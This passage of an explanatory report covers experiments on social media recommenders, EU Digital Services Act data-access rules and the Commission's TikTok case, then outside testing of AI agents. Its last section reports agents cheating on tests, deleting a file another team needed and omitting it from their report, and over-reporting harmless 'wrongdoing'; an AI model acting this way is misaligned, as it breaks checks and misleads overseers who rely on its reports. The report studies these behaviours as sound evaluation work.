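None of the changes in the last column was significant. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching the algorithm off moved it 0.02 in the same direction, which could easily be chance.

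The switching-off comparison had about three times as many participants, so a small sample doesn't explain why it found no effect. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the index should have fallen by 0.12. The p-value for the switching-off result implies an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a fall that large.

The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. The algorithmic feed has a larger share of conservative posts, and people who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Posts from those accounts then appear in their chronological feed too. In a small subsample, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent the experiment on the algorithmic feed than for people who had not. People would still follow those accounts after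 the algorithm was switched off, which could also explain why Meta's experiments found no change in attitudes.

This mechanism is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the persistence is inferred from different groups of people. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also be easier for an algorithm to influence. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't remove the difference between the effects of switching on and switching off, but Gauthier and colleagues say they can't rule out unrecorded characteristics such as personality. People may also follow conservative accounts because their views have become more conservative, so the new follows could be an effect of the change in attitudes as well as a cause.

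The evidence that the feed changed some opinions is stronger, because it comes from random assignment. The changes seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. Neither switch affected party identification or hostility towards the other party. The results apply to active US users of X in the summer of 2023, a year before Elon Musk endorsed Trump.

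### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered one kind of content instead of the whole feed, and did find a change in hostility between parties. They recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X in a browser, and 1,256 completed the study in the summer of 2024. A browser extension intercepted each person's "For You" feed and sent it to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four.

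After three days without changes, the extension reordered the feeds for a week. In one experiment it pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. In the other, it inserted flagged posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

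Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare this to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. The intervals are wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling, so the true effects could be close to zero or about twice the estimates. But the feelings moved in opposite directions, as expected, and surveys inside the feed gave similar results. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few of them guessed what answers the researchers hoped for.

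A 23% increase in exposure had about as much effect as a 91% reduction. That may be chance, or the added posts may have had an unusually strong effect because the researchers inserted only ones that agreed with the participant's politics. This mismatch makes it hard to predict how much a platform would achieve by adjusting its ranking slightly.

An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain concludes that removing hostility from feeds may affect users where changing the political mix doesn't. This would reconcile Piccardi and colleagues' result with Meta's like-minded experiment, which demoted posts based on who had shared them rather than their content. The expert also warns that Piccardi and colleagues studied people with very political feeds at the height of an election campaign.

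They also surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so their results don't show how long the effect lasts. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports lower polarisation in a later six-month experiment. The post calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent, but the new ranking was running for all six months, so the experiment can't show what happens after the ranking stops.

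### Choosing videos on an imitation of YouTube

Researchers can't easily reorder YouTube's recommendations for thousands of people, so Liu, Hu and colleagues built a website that resembled YouTube for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They used it to run four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, with 8,883 participants in total.

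In three of the experiments, participants answered questions about their views and returned a week later to watch videos. After an opening video, they chose each next video from four recommendations, which the team had taken from YouTube's own network and rearranged. A "slanted" system offered three videos on the same side as the last one and one from the other side, while a "balanced" system offered two of each. The fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole theory by showing some people increasingly extreme videos and others videos that were all equally extreme.

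Participants chose which recommended videos to watch, which made the test more realistic than assigning every video. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their political attitudes. This is good evidence that a single session of one-sided recommendations does not radicalise large numbers of people.

But the systems differed only slightly. Someone who made four or five random choices would watch only about one more video on the same side as the previous one under the slanted system than under the other. Each session lasted 15 to 30 minutes, whereas real users may watch for years. Liu and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out long-term effects or effects on small, vulnerable groups. They did find that the opening video affected moderates, so videos could change opinions in this setting even though the recommendation systems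 hardly did.

### What would tie user change to long-horizon reinforcement learning

The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues is the best evidence here that a deployed recommender changed what people think, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning was responsible. A system that only predicts engagement could have introduced people to the same activists. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, even the short-sighted recommender shifted preferences. An auditor therefore can't infer how a company trained its recommender from a change in the people who use it.

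A better test would compare two versions of one recommender that have the same training data and reward and differ only in the discount factor. The operator would randomly assign each person to one version for several months and survey their tastes and beliefs before and after. If people using the long-horizon version changed more, the longer horizon would be the cause.

That still wouldn't show that the recommender had learned to benefit from changing people. The long-horizon version might simply keep them in the app longer and expose them to more of everything. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's stricter criterion, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't affect preferences.

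An operator could approximate this comparison by using its logs to simulate two sets of users, one whose tastes respond to recommendations and one whose tastes don't. It would train a copy of the recommender on each set, then compare what the two copies recommend to people with the same history. The accuracy of the result would depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. An outsider has neither the logs nor the training system needed to run this test.

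Even a positive result wouldn't prove harm. The definition would also cover a music app that plays jazz to newcomers because people who hear enough of it come to love it. Someone would still have to decide which changes are unwelcome. Carroll and colleagues' comparison with users' original preferences is only a rough guide, since people often change their tastes willingly.

The time horizon in the company's documents also matters, because it affects whether the system has an incentive to change users' tastes. A system like YouTube's in 2018, which added up rewards over a few hours, would get almost no extra reward in training for a change of taste whose benefit came a month later. It could still change users as a side effect, but the argument that it has an incentive to do so over months would be much weaker.

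Sock puppets can't show whether a recommender changes its users, because an account that follows a fixed script has no preferences or beliefs to change. They therefore can't detect user tampering, in which a recommender changes a person's preferences and then benefits from her new behaviour.

Sock puppets can record recommendations, but they can't show whether those recommendations would harden a real person's views, soften them or leave them unchanged. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the recommender showed partisan readers articles from the opposing side before showing them more from their own. In 2024, TikTok showed Democratic test accounts many videos attacking Democrats. Both patterns look suspicious, but a recommender that only predicted watch time could have produced the same feeds. Researchers could have a language model play a user whose opinions shift, but the shifts would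 depend on the model's training and instructions, so researchers would still need evidence from real people to know whether the shifts were realistic.

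## Legal rights of access to platform data

Answering several of the questions these audits left open would require data that only the companies hold. Researchers could use TikTok's watch-time records to test whether engagement explains the partisan skew in its 2024 recommendations. They could use its log of software changes to investigate why bots that started in late July 2024 got so many more videos on their topic than bots that started in early June. The DSA gives regulators and researchers a legal claim to such data. Regulators have used their powers against several platforms, but in September 2026 researchers were still waiting for their first non-public dataset.

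### Why voluntary access was not enough

Researchers used to depend on tools that platforms chose to provide. Twitter gave academics a free application programming interface (API), which let their software request posts from its servers. Meta ran CrowdTangle, which tracked how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. According to Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Twitter withdrew its free API in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle a year later. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, complain of high fees for X's API and of gaps and bugs in TikTok's.

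Researchers who collected data without permission took a legal risk. AlgorithmWatch ended a study of Instagram's feed in 2021 after what it described as a threat from Facebook. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published research on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2024, but a small organisation may not be able to afford a defence.

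A company can also influence what outsiders find in a public database. Reuters reported in December 2025, based on internal documents, that Meta had identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to search its ad library for scams. Staff ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. This removed real scams, but a regulator who used those search terms would see a cleaner sample of ads than Meta's users did. Random samples drawn from the company's full records would be much harder to clean up in advance.

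### Four ways in

The DSA's access rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), these include services run by Meta, X, Google, TikTok and AliExpress, and the Commission added ChatGPT to the list in August 2026.

| Legal basis | Who gets access | What they can get | Who decides |
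|---|---|---|---|
| Article 40(12) | Independent researchers, including those at non-profit bodies | Data already public on the platform | The platform, subject to enforcement by the Commission |
| Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers | Specified non-public data | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
| Articles 40(1), 69 and 72 | Regulators | Data, explanations, inspections, access to databases and algorithms | The regulators themselves |
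| Article 37 | An auditing firm | The records and systems it needs to check compliance | The platform chooses and pays the firm |

Regulators have the strongest powers. Article 40(1) of the EU's Digital Services Act lets them demand the data they need to check compliance. *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) presents this power as part of a toolbox for opening the platforms' "black box". Article 69 lets the Commission inspect a company's premises and have staff explain its algorithms, and Article 72 lets it order access to databases and algorithms while it monitors compliance. Vetted researchers, by contrast, get only the data described in their approved applications.

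Researchers could still get a great deal of data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure for requesting it, gives examples of what they can request. These include records of what individual users saw and did, the data used to personalise recommendations, change logs for content moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company compares versions of a feature on different users.

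Individual viewing records would show how many people receive an extreme feed, and past A/B tests would provide evidence about causes. The list doesn't include ordering a new experiment, such as one comparing a short-sighted recommender with a long-horizon one. The research must also concern systemic risks in the EU, so a team studying only an American election would not qualify.

### How a request is supposed to proceed

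Suppose researchers in Vienna want to know how many European teenagers get TikTok feeds dominated by dieting videos. They can start with TikTok's data catalogue, where the company must describe data that researchers may request. They may also request data that isn't in the catalogue. If the data are available elsewhere, the researchers must explain why that source is inadequate, for example because it is unreliable.

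They then apply through the Commission's online portal, either to the Austrian *Digital Services Coordinator*, the national authority that supervises the DSA, or directly to its Irish counterpart, Coimisiún na Meán. The Austrian authority can give only an initial assessment. The Irish regulator makes the decision because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland. At the time of its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), Coimisiún na Meán was responsible for 15 of the 25 services on the list.

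Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. Researchers must:

1. belong to a research organisation;
2. be independent of commercial interests;
3. disclose their funding;
4. show that they can keep the data secure and confidential;
5. show that the data and time frames are necessary and proportionate;
6. study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them;
7. commit to publishing the results free of charge.

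If the team meets the conditions, the regulator sends TikTok a *reasoned request*, a legal demand that specifies the data, the form of access, and the start and end dates. The regulator also publishes a summary of the request. TikTok can ask for an amendment on two grounds: that it doesn't have the data, or that providing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator must then consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how far the proposed form of access would reduce it.

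If TikTok disagrees with the regulator's decision, it can propose mediation at its own expense. The regulator doesn't have to take part, and if mediation fails, the decision stands.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides on the application | 80 working days, which it can extend if it gives reasons |
| Platform asks for an amendment | 15 days |
| Regulator decides on the amendment | 15 days |
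| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Mediation begins | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

Tech Policy Press' *Time to deliver* also gives a maximum of 30 days for the amendment stage. If every step took its full time, researchers would wait 145 working days plus 30 days, or about seven and a half months, for any data. A lawsuit could lengthen the wait. The Irish law firm Matheson, which advises companies on the process, writes in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that a platform may be able to challenge the whole request through the appeal routes in Irish broadcasting law.

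For sensitive data, the regulator can require a *secure processing environment*, where researchers analyze the data on the system that holds it and can't take a copy away. Researchers log in individually, and the operator must record what they do and provide enough computing power for the project. The platform has to supply documentation such as codebooks and change logs, and can't restrict which analysis software the researchers use. The regulator can withdraw access if the researchers stop meeting the conditions.

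### The first refusals

Goanta and Iamnitchi's experience shows how demanding the conditions are in practice. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's API didn't reliably provide, and for non-public data such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines.

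The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, finding that it failed five of the seven conditions. The team had not proved its members' affiliation, partly because it had sent documents in a language other than English or Irish. It had also given too little detail on its independence, its data security, why it needed the data and time frames, and what it would publish.

Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They treated the application like a request for research funding, but it was a legal procedure under Irish law that needed their universities' lawyers, data protection officers and security staff. They also applied before the regulator had published its guidance. Still, two of the three had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure. Researchers without such experience or institutional support would probably have found it harder.

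The national authorities had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a conference talk that none had been approved, as Bruns (2026) reported on 16 September in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. No approval appears to have been made public since.

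Even an application that arrived on 19 May should have had a decision by about 10 September under the normal time limit. So if Weller's account was correct, the authorities had refused or delayed all 49 applications, except any that researchers withdrew. Weller said that the authorities often ask applicants several rounds of questions, so some delayed applications may still be approved. The process has been slow so far, but no request is known to have reached a platform, so it's too early to tell whether platforms will obstruct it.

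### Privacy and trade secrets

While the rules were being drafted, platforms argued that their data were too sensitive to entrust to researchers, and there is a good precedent for that concern. In 2014, an academic at Cambridge University used a personality quiz to collect data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never taken it, and passed the data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. A viewing history can reveal a person's illness or sexuality even without a name attached. Unlike people who donate their data, the users in an Article 40(4) dataset may not have agreed to take part, because the rules let researchers rely on legal grounds other than consent.

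Bruns records the reply that the same platforms sell data to paying customers. This casts doubt on some companies' motives, but selling access to public posts is less intrusive than handing over private viewing histories. The secure environment is a better answer because it would make copying millions of records difficult and leave evidence of what a researcher did, though it wouldn't stop her from looking up someone she knew.

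Trade secrets are harder to protect because researchers must publish their results. Suppose a team reports that TikTok gives a video far more exposure once viewers watch at least 80% of it. Competitors could copy the rule, and spammers could design videos to exploit it. Under the regulation, commercial concerns can justify stricter conditions but don't automatically justify a refusal. A regulator could, for instance, let the team publish how often dieting videos appear but not the ranking formula.

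These safeguards make research harder to verify. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that reviewers can't check the analysis if contracts prevent researchers from sharing the data. Public trust in a finding would then depend on another approved team repeating the work, which could take most of a year to arrange.

Auditors need not only a right to platform data but also data in a form that can reveal harm. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the DSA never defines "data" and that platforms favour a narrow reading limited to aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Aggregated data could hide the harm in the Vienna example. If one teenager in 5,000 saw 500 dieting videos a day and the others saw 5, the average would be 5.1. TikTok could report that average accurately without revealing that anyone saw 500.

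### Public data and the decision against X

Article 40(12) should be simpler, because it covers only data that anyone can see on the platform. Researchers apply directly to the company, which must provide the data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. They don't need to work at a university, but they must disclose their funding, protect the data and be independent of commercial interests.

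In practice, according to Bruns, procedures differ widely between platforms, and some platforms respond poorly. Platforms also disagree about which data are public. Researchers who get no answer have few options. Coimisiún na Meán can't make a request on their behalf, and the Commission doesn't rule on individual cases. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) advise researchers to report problems so that the Commission can look for a pattern.

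The European Commission opened proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok that included suspected failures to give researchers access to public data. AliExpress settled that part of its case in June 2025 with binding commitments. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach because their procedures for requesting data were burdensome and likely to leave researchers with partial or unreliable data.

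The case against X went furthest, ending in the Commission's first decision that a platform had broken the DSA and a €120 million fine on 5 December 2025. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users, that its advertising database was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. X's terms of service prohibited even eligible researchers from scraping, or automatically copying, public posts. The decision established that a platform can break the law by blocking researchers, but it came 17 months after the preliminary findings, too late to help researchers who had wanted to study elections during that time.

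Researchers have tried going to court to get data faster. In February 2025, shortly before Germany's federal election, a Berlin court ordered X, in an interim ruling, to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International public data about the campaign. X contested the order, and the court dismissed Democracy Reporting International's application in May, after the election. Peers writes that EU case law has not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA in court alongside the Commission.

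### What the paid audits contain

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires each very large platform to pay an independent firm to audit its compliance with the Act every year. The platform publishes the firm's report alongside its own assessment of the risks it creates. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) examines the reports that had appeared by 1 December 2026, when some were still missing.

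Child safety was the most prominent subject. Most companies compared their procedures with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

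That rating shows that an auditor can criticise the client that pays it. It also shows the limits of an audit, since Pornhub kept its policy after receiving the same rating twice, and only the Commission can impose a fine in response to a bad rating.

The companies also wrote more about generative AI than they had in 2025. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. The report doesn't make clear whether this figure covers all the AI-generated videos on the platform. TikTok would have labelled nearly all of them if there were 80 million, but only about a quarter if there were 300 million.

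Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports measure companies against the DSA's list of risks and don't establish whether users are safe. For example, an auditor may be able to confirm that a company has a system for diversifying feeds, but an outsider would also want to know how many similar videos people still receive.

### The TikTok "rabbit hole" finding

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission used its own investigative powers to challenge TikTok's recommender. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed responds to interest in subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image by recommending more of the same. The Commission alleges that TikTok failed to assess this risk properly, as Article 34 of the DSA requires, and failed to take effective measures against it, as Article 35 requires.

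Most of the evidence remains confidential. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators obtained TikTok's internal records, studied about 20,000 videos, and consulted mental health specialists and system designers. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because the allegation concerns repetition. Hundreds of videos about what someone eats in a day could harm a teenager with an eating disorder, even though a single one may be harmless.

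Officials said they hadn't needed access to the exact algorithm. That is plausible, because the Commission has to show that the feed creates a foreseeable risk and that TikTok's response was inadequate. It doesn't have to show how TikTok trained its recommender or that the company intended harm. Outside tests can help establish the risk, and TikTok's documents can help show that its response was inadequate.

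The number of videos sampled is a poor measure of how strong the tests were. Twenty thousand videos from ten accounts would be much weaker evidence than the same number from a thousand accounts, and nobody outside the case knows how many accounts the investigators used or whether they ran controls. Officials kept the methods secret to stop platforms from gaming the tests, which seems a reasonable concern given Reuters's account of Meta's ad library. TikTok can examine the Commission's file, but independent researchers can't yet check whether the conclusions follow from the data.

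Part of the case can be checked against TikTok's 2025 risk assessment. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that the company had recognised the danger of what it calls "Concentrated Content". TikTok rated the broader category of online engagement risks medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. To support the lower rating, it cited its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its diversification system deals with videos that are allowed, so the number of removals can't show whether that system works. TikTok also doesn't state in the assessment how much repetition it tolerates.

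The Commission says TikTok's safeguards don't work well enough. According to Martin, officials said refreshing the feed helps only briefly and pressing "Not interested" stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that TikTok prioritizes viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

In the experiment with cloned TikTok accounts, the button outweighed viewing time, which seems to contradict that explanation. But those accounts pressed it far more persistently than most people would, so it may still fail for someone who presses it a few times and keeps lingering on the videos. The experiment also didn't test videos about sadness or body image.

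The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok should change the feed's design. Its suggestions include relying more on what users say they want, disabling viewing time as a signal, making the controls easier to find and use, and testing the algorithm regularly. Disabling viewing time would be a drastic change, since an audit in early 2025 found it was the strongest signal on TikTok. The recommender would have much less information about people who never press a button. That might protect a teenager who can't stop watching distressing videos, but it might also make the feed less relevant for everyone else. A randomised test could measure both effects, and the Commission could require TikTok to publish the results.

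A TikTok spokesperson called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that they distorted how the platform works, according to Bot Mutiny. TikTok can reply to the findings in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it makes a final decision. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of the company's annual worldwide turnover. Neither TikTok nor ByteDance publishes that figure, so outsiders can't calculate the maximum fine.

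Officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social network's engagement-based recommender. They also said it had inspired part of the proposed KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying only on engagement when recommending content to children. If the TikTok case took as long as the last stage of the case against X, a final decision would come in spring 2028.

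### Proposals in Britain and the position in the United States

The United Kingdom has laws on online safety but no working equivalent of Article 40(4). On 9 September 2026, an expert taskforce recommended three ways to improve access, including clearer legal guidance on scraping public pages and measures to strengthen and standardise data donation (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

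The most ambitious proposal is a *statutory data intermediary*, an independent body that could accredit researchers, manage the data and arrange secure access. It could build up legal and security expertise once and reuse it, whereas Goanta and Iamnitchi encountered a system in the EU where each university has to do this itself for every application. But if the intermediary were slow or short of money, it would hold up access for everyone who relied on it, as the queue at the Irish regulator suggests. The proposals are not yet law, although the taskforce sees the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 as a foundation for them.

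The United States has no federal law that gives researchers a general right to platform data. Senators first introduced a bill to create one, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, in 2021, but Congress has not passed it. American researchers have instead gained some protection for collecting data themselves. Christian Sandvig, who co-wrote "Auditing Algorithms", and other researchers sued the government over the computer-crime law that had made fake accounts seem risky. In 2020, a federal judge in Washington concluded that merely breaking a website's terms of service is not a crime under that law. A platform can still close researchers' fake accounts or sue the researchers for breach of contract.

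Lawsuits against the platforms have had more effect. Boutopoulou describes a multi-billion-dollar settlement in which Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to introduce default time limits and other protections for American teenagers. She asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. Without access to data, the public would have to rely largely on Meta's own account of the results.

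The US government has also criticised European enforcement as censorship, and the dispute has led to threats of tariffs, according to PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case*. This is a weak objection to research access, since letting researchers study videos doesn't remove any of them. It is a stronger objection to the remedies in the TikTok case, because a rule about which signals a recommender may use would change which lawful videos people see, even though officials stressed that they were not asking for content to be taken down.

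## Testing AI agents from outside

A recommender responds to a swipe by showing another video, but an AI agent given a request may run code, send an email or delete a file. Outsiders who test agents usually have black-box access, as feed auditors do, and each method of auditing a feed has a counterpart for agents. Some of the work is easier with agents, because a tester can use a company's API to start every conversation from scratch, supply any history, and repeat the same request a thousand times, none of which TikTok allows. But the model processes everything in the test and may detect that it is being tested.

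### Simulated users and staged tasks

The counterpart of a sock puppet is a simulated user, which is a program (usually a language model) that plays the user's part. Testers combine it with a staged task, in which the agent's files, emails and tools may also be made up.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Petri, an open-source tool that automates this with three models. An *auditor* tests a *target*, and a *judge* scores the result. Each run begins with a *seed*, a short description of a situation to explore.

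Suppose the auditor uses a seed that tests whether the target will report its employer's wrongdoing. The auditor invents a company, writes the target's instructions, and asks the target to summarise some documents for a meeting. When the target tries to open a document, the auditor makes up the contents and returns them as if a real tool had found the file. The target responds, and the auditor decides what happens next. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the exchange continues for up to 30 turns. The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and cites the messages that support each score.

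The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, which nobody can do with a TikTok account. Branching like this helps to find failures but makes it harder to say how common they are. If a model misbehaves in 5% of attempts, an auditor that tries ten independent branches has a 40% chance of seeing misbehaviour at least once.

In a pilot with 14 models and 111 seeds, Anthropic found that models sometimes tried to report "wrongdoing" that was explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. A single transcript is enough to show that a model can do this. The average scores are harder to interpret because, as Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) acknowledges, their absolute values depend on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that could bring out a behaviour.

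Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had the best overall score in the pilot, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people outside the company will find the results credible.

Testing an agent with invented instructions and tools may not reflect the product people use, just as testing TikTok's website may not reflect its app. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside its real *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools. According to Meridian Labs, the product supplies its own instructions and tools, and the auditor only plays the user.

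### How simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people replace the simulated user in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. Each participant received a role, such as a customer booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and dealt with the same agent as the simulated users. Three separate groups covered the same 165 tasks so the team could measure how much people differ. The team then compared 31 language models in the user's role.

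On a 0–100 index combining six measures, the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their details at the start, and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that makes agents look more successful than they are with people.

About two fifths of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people comes from communication style, such as politeness and punctuation, which may have little effect on whether the agent books the right flight. Some simulators came much closer to people on task success. When the team grouped tasks by difficulty, success rates differed by an average of 8 percentage points between groups of people, 10 between people and GPT-4o, and 17 between people and GPT-5.1. A carefully chosen simulator may therefore be adequate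 for measuring whether an agent completes a task, but is a poor guide to how the agent treats a confused or angry customer. The actual gap may be wider, because the participants were paid to play roles and had no real booking at stake.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shopping tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model simulated the user. If two companies test their agents with different simulators, a gap of that size between the agents' success rates could come entirely from the simulators.

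Simulated users also made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an agent that serves those customers badly could still pass a simulated test.

### Gray Swan's comparison of cheating by agents

On 1 December 2026, the AI security firm Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent passes a task's checks but violates the task's intent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

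The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. The table shows the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal's article.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
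| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but the order near the top is much less certain. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. If that amounts to 125 runs per model, Astra's 0.8% represents a single run, and its true rate could be above 4%. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

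An average over scenarios also hides where the cheating happens. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, as does a model that cheats once in every 25 runs of every scenario. A company could avoid the first model's cheating by not using it for one kind of job, but that wouldn't work for the second model. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which should help distinguish these cases. But the firm chose the 25 scenarios itself, so 4.1% is not an estimate of how often Opus 5.5 cheats its customers.

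According to Faisal, Gray Swan funds the public tests itself and has written rules on conflicts of interest, but AI developers also pay it for private testing. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes that most public data on model safety come from the developers' own tests, which makes Gray Swan's independence valuable.

Other testers have found quite different rates. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates in its cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, included 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These were older models on different tasks, so the figures neither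 confirm nor contradict Gray Swan's.

Instructions alone can change how often AI agents cheat several-fold. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% under the ordinary instructions to 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Four models cheated more under some of the stricter prompts, but each model ran each task only once per prompt, so this could easily be chance.

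Sometimes the instructions don't make clear what counts as cheating. In a staged chess game, GPT-6 Astra was told that the test would measure "your ability" to play, and a chess program was available on the same computer. Astra used the program in all 20 attempts. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, and Astra then used the program in none of five attempts. Five attempts are few, but chance can't plausibly explain the change. The original result might still worry someone who expected the agent to ask about the program or mention it in its final report, which it never did.

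Someone also has to find the cheating in a long record. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes a test by Meta that used 169 records of AI research agents, averaging 264 commands each. The typical record contained one cheating command. Models were scored on both how many of the cheating commands they found and how many of the commands they flagged were actually cheating. The best model scored 65 out of 100, and all but two scored below 53. Meta had inserted the cheating in 128 of the records, which may have made it easier or harder to find than real cheating.

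Labelling errors matter most for the best models. If Astra's score is based on one run, one mistaken label could reduce it to zero or double it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a reader by building loopholes into its tasks and using software to detect when an agent uses them. This makes the count reliable for those loopholes, but it could miss an agent that found a different one.

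### Donated conversations and agent logs

Researchers need real conversations, not just staged tasks, to learn what people ask of an assistant and how often it fails them. An early collection is WildChat, which Wenting Zhao and colleagues released in 2024. They gathered about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT through a public website to anyone who agreed to let them record and publish the exchanges. The site required no account, so it probably attracted people who wanted free access or anonymity, and their conversations may not resemble those of paying customers.

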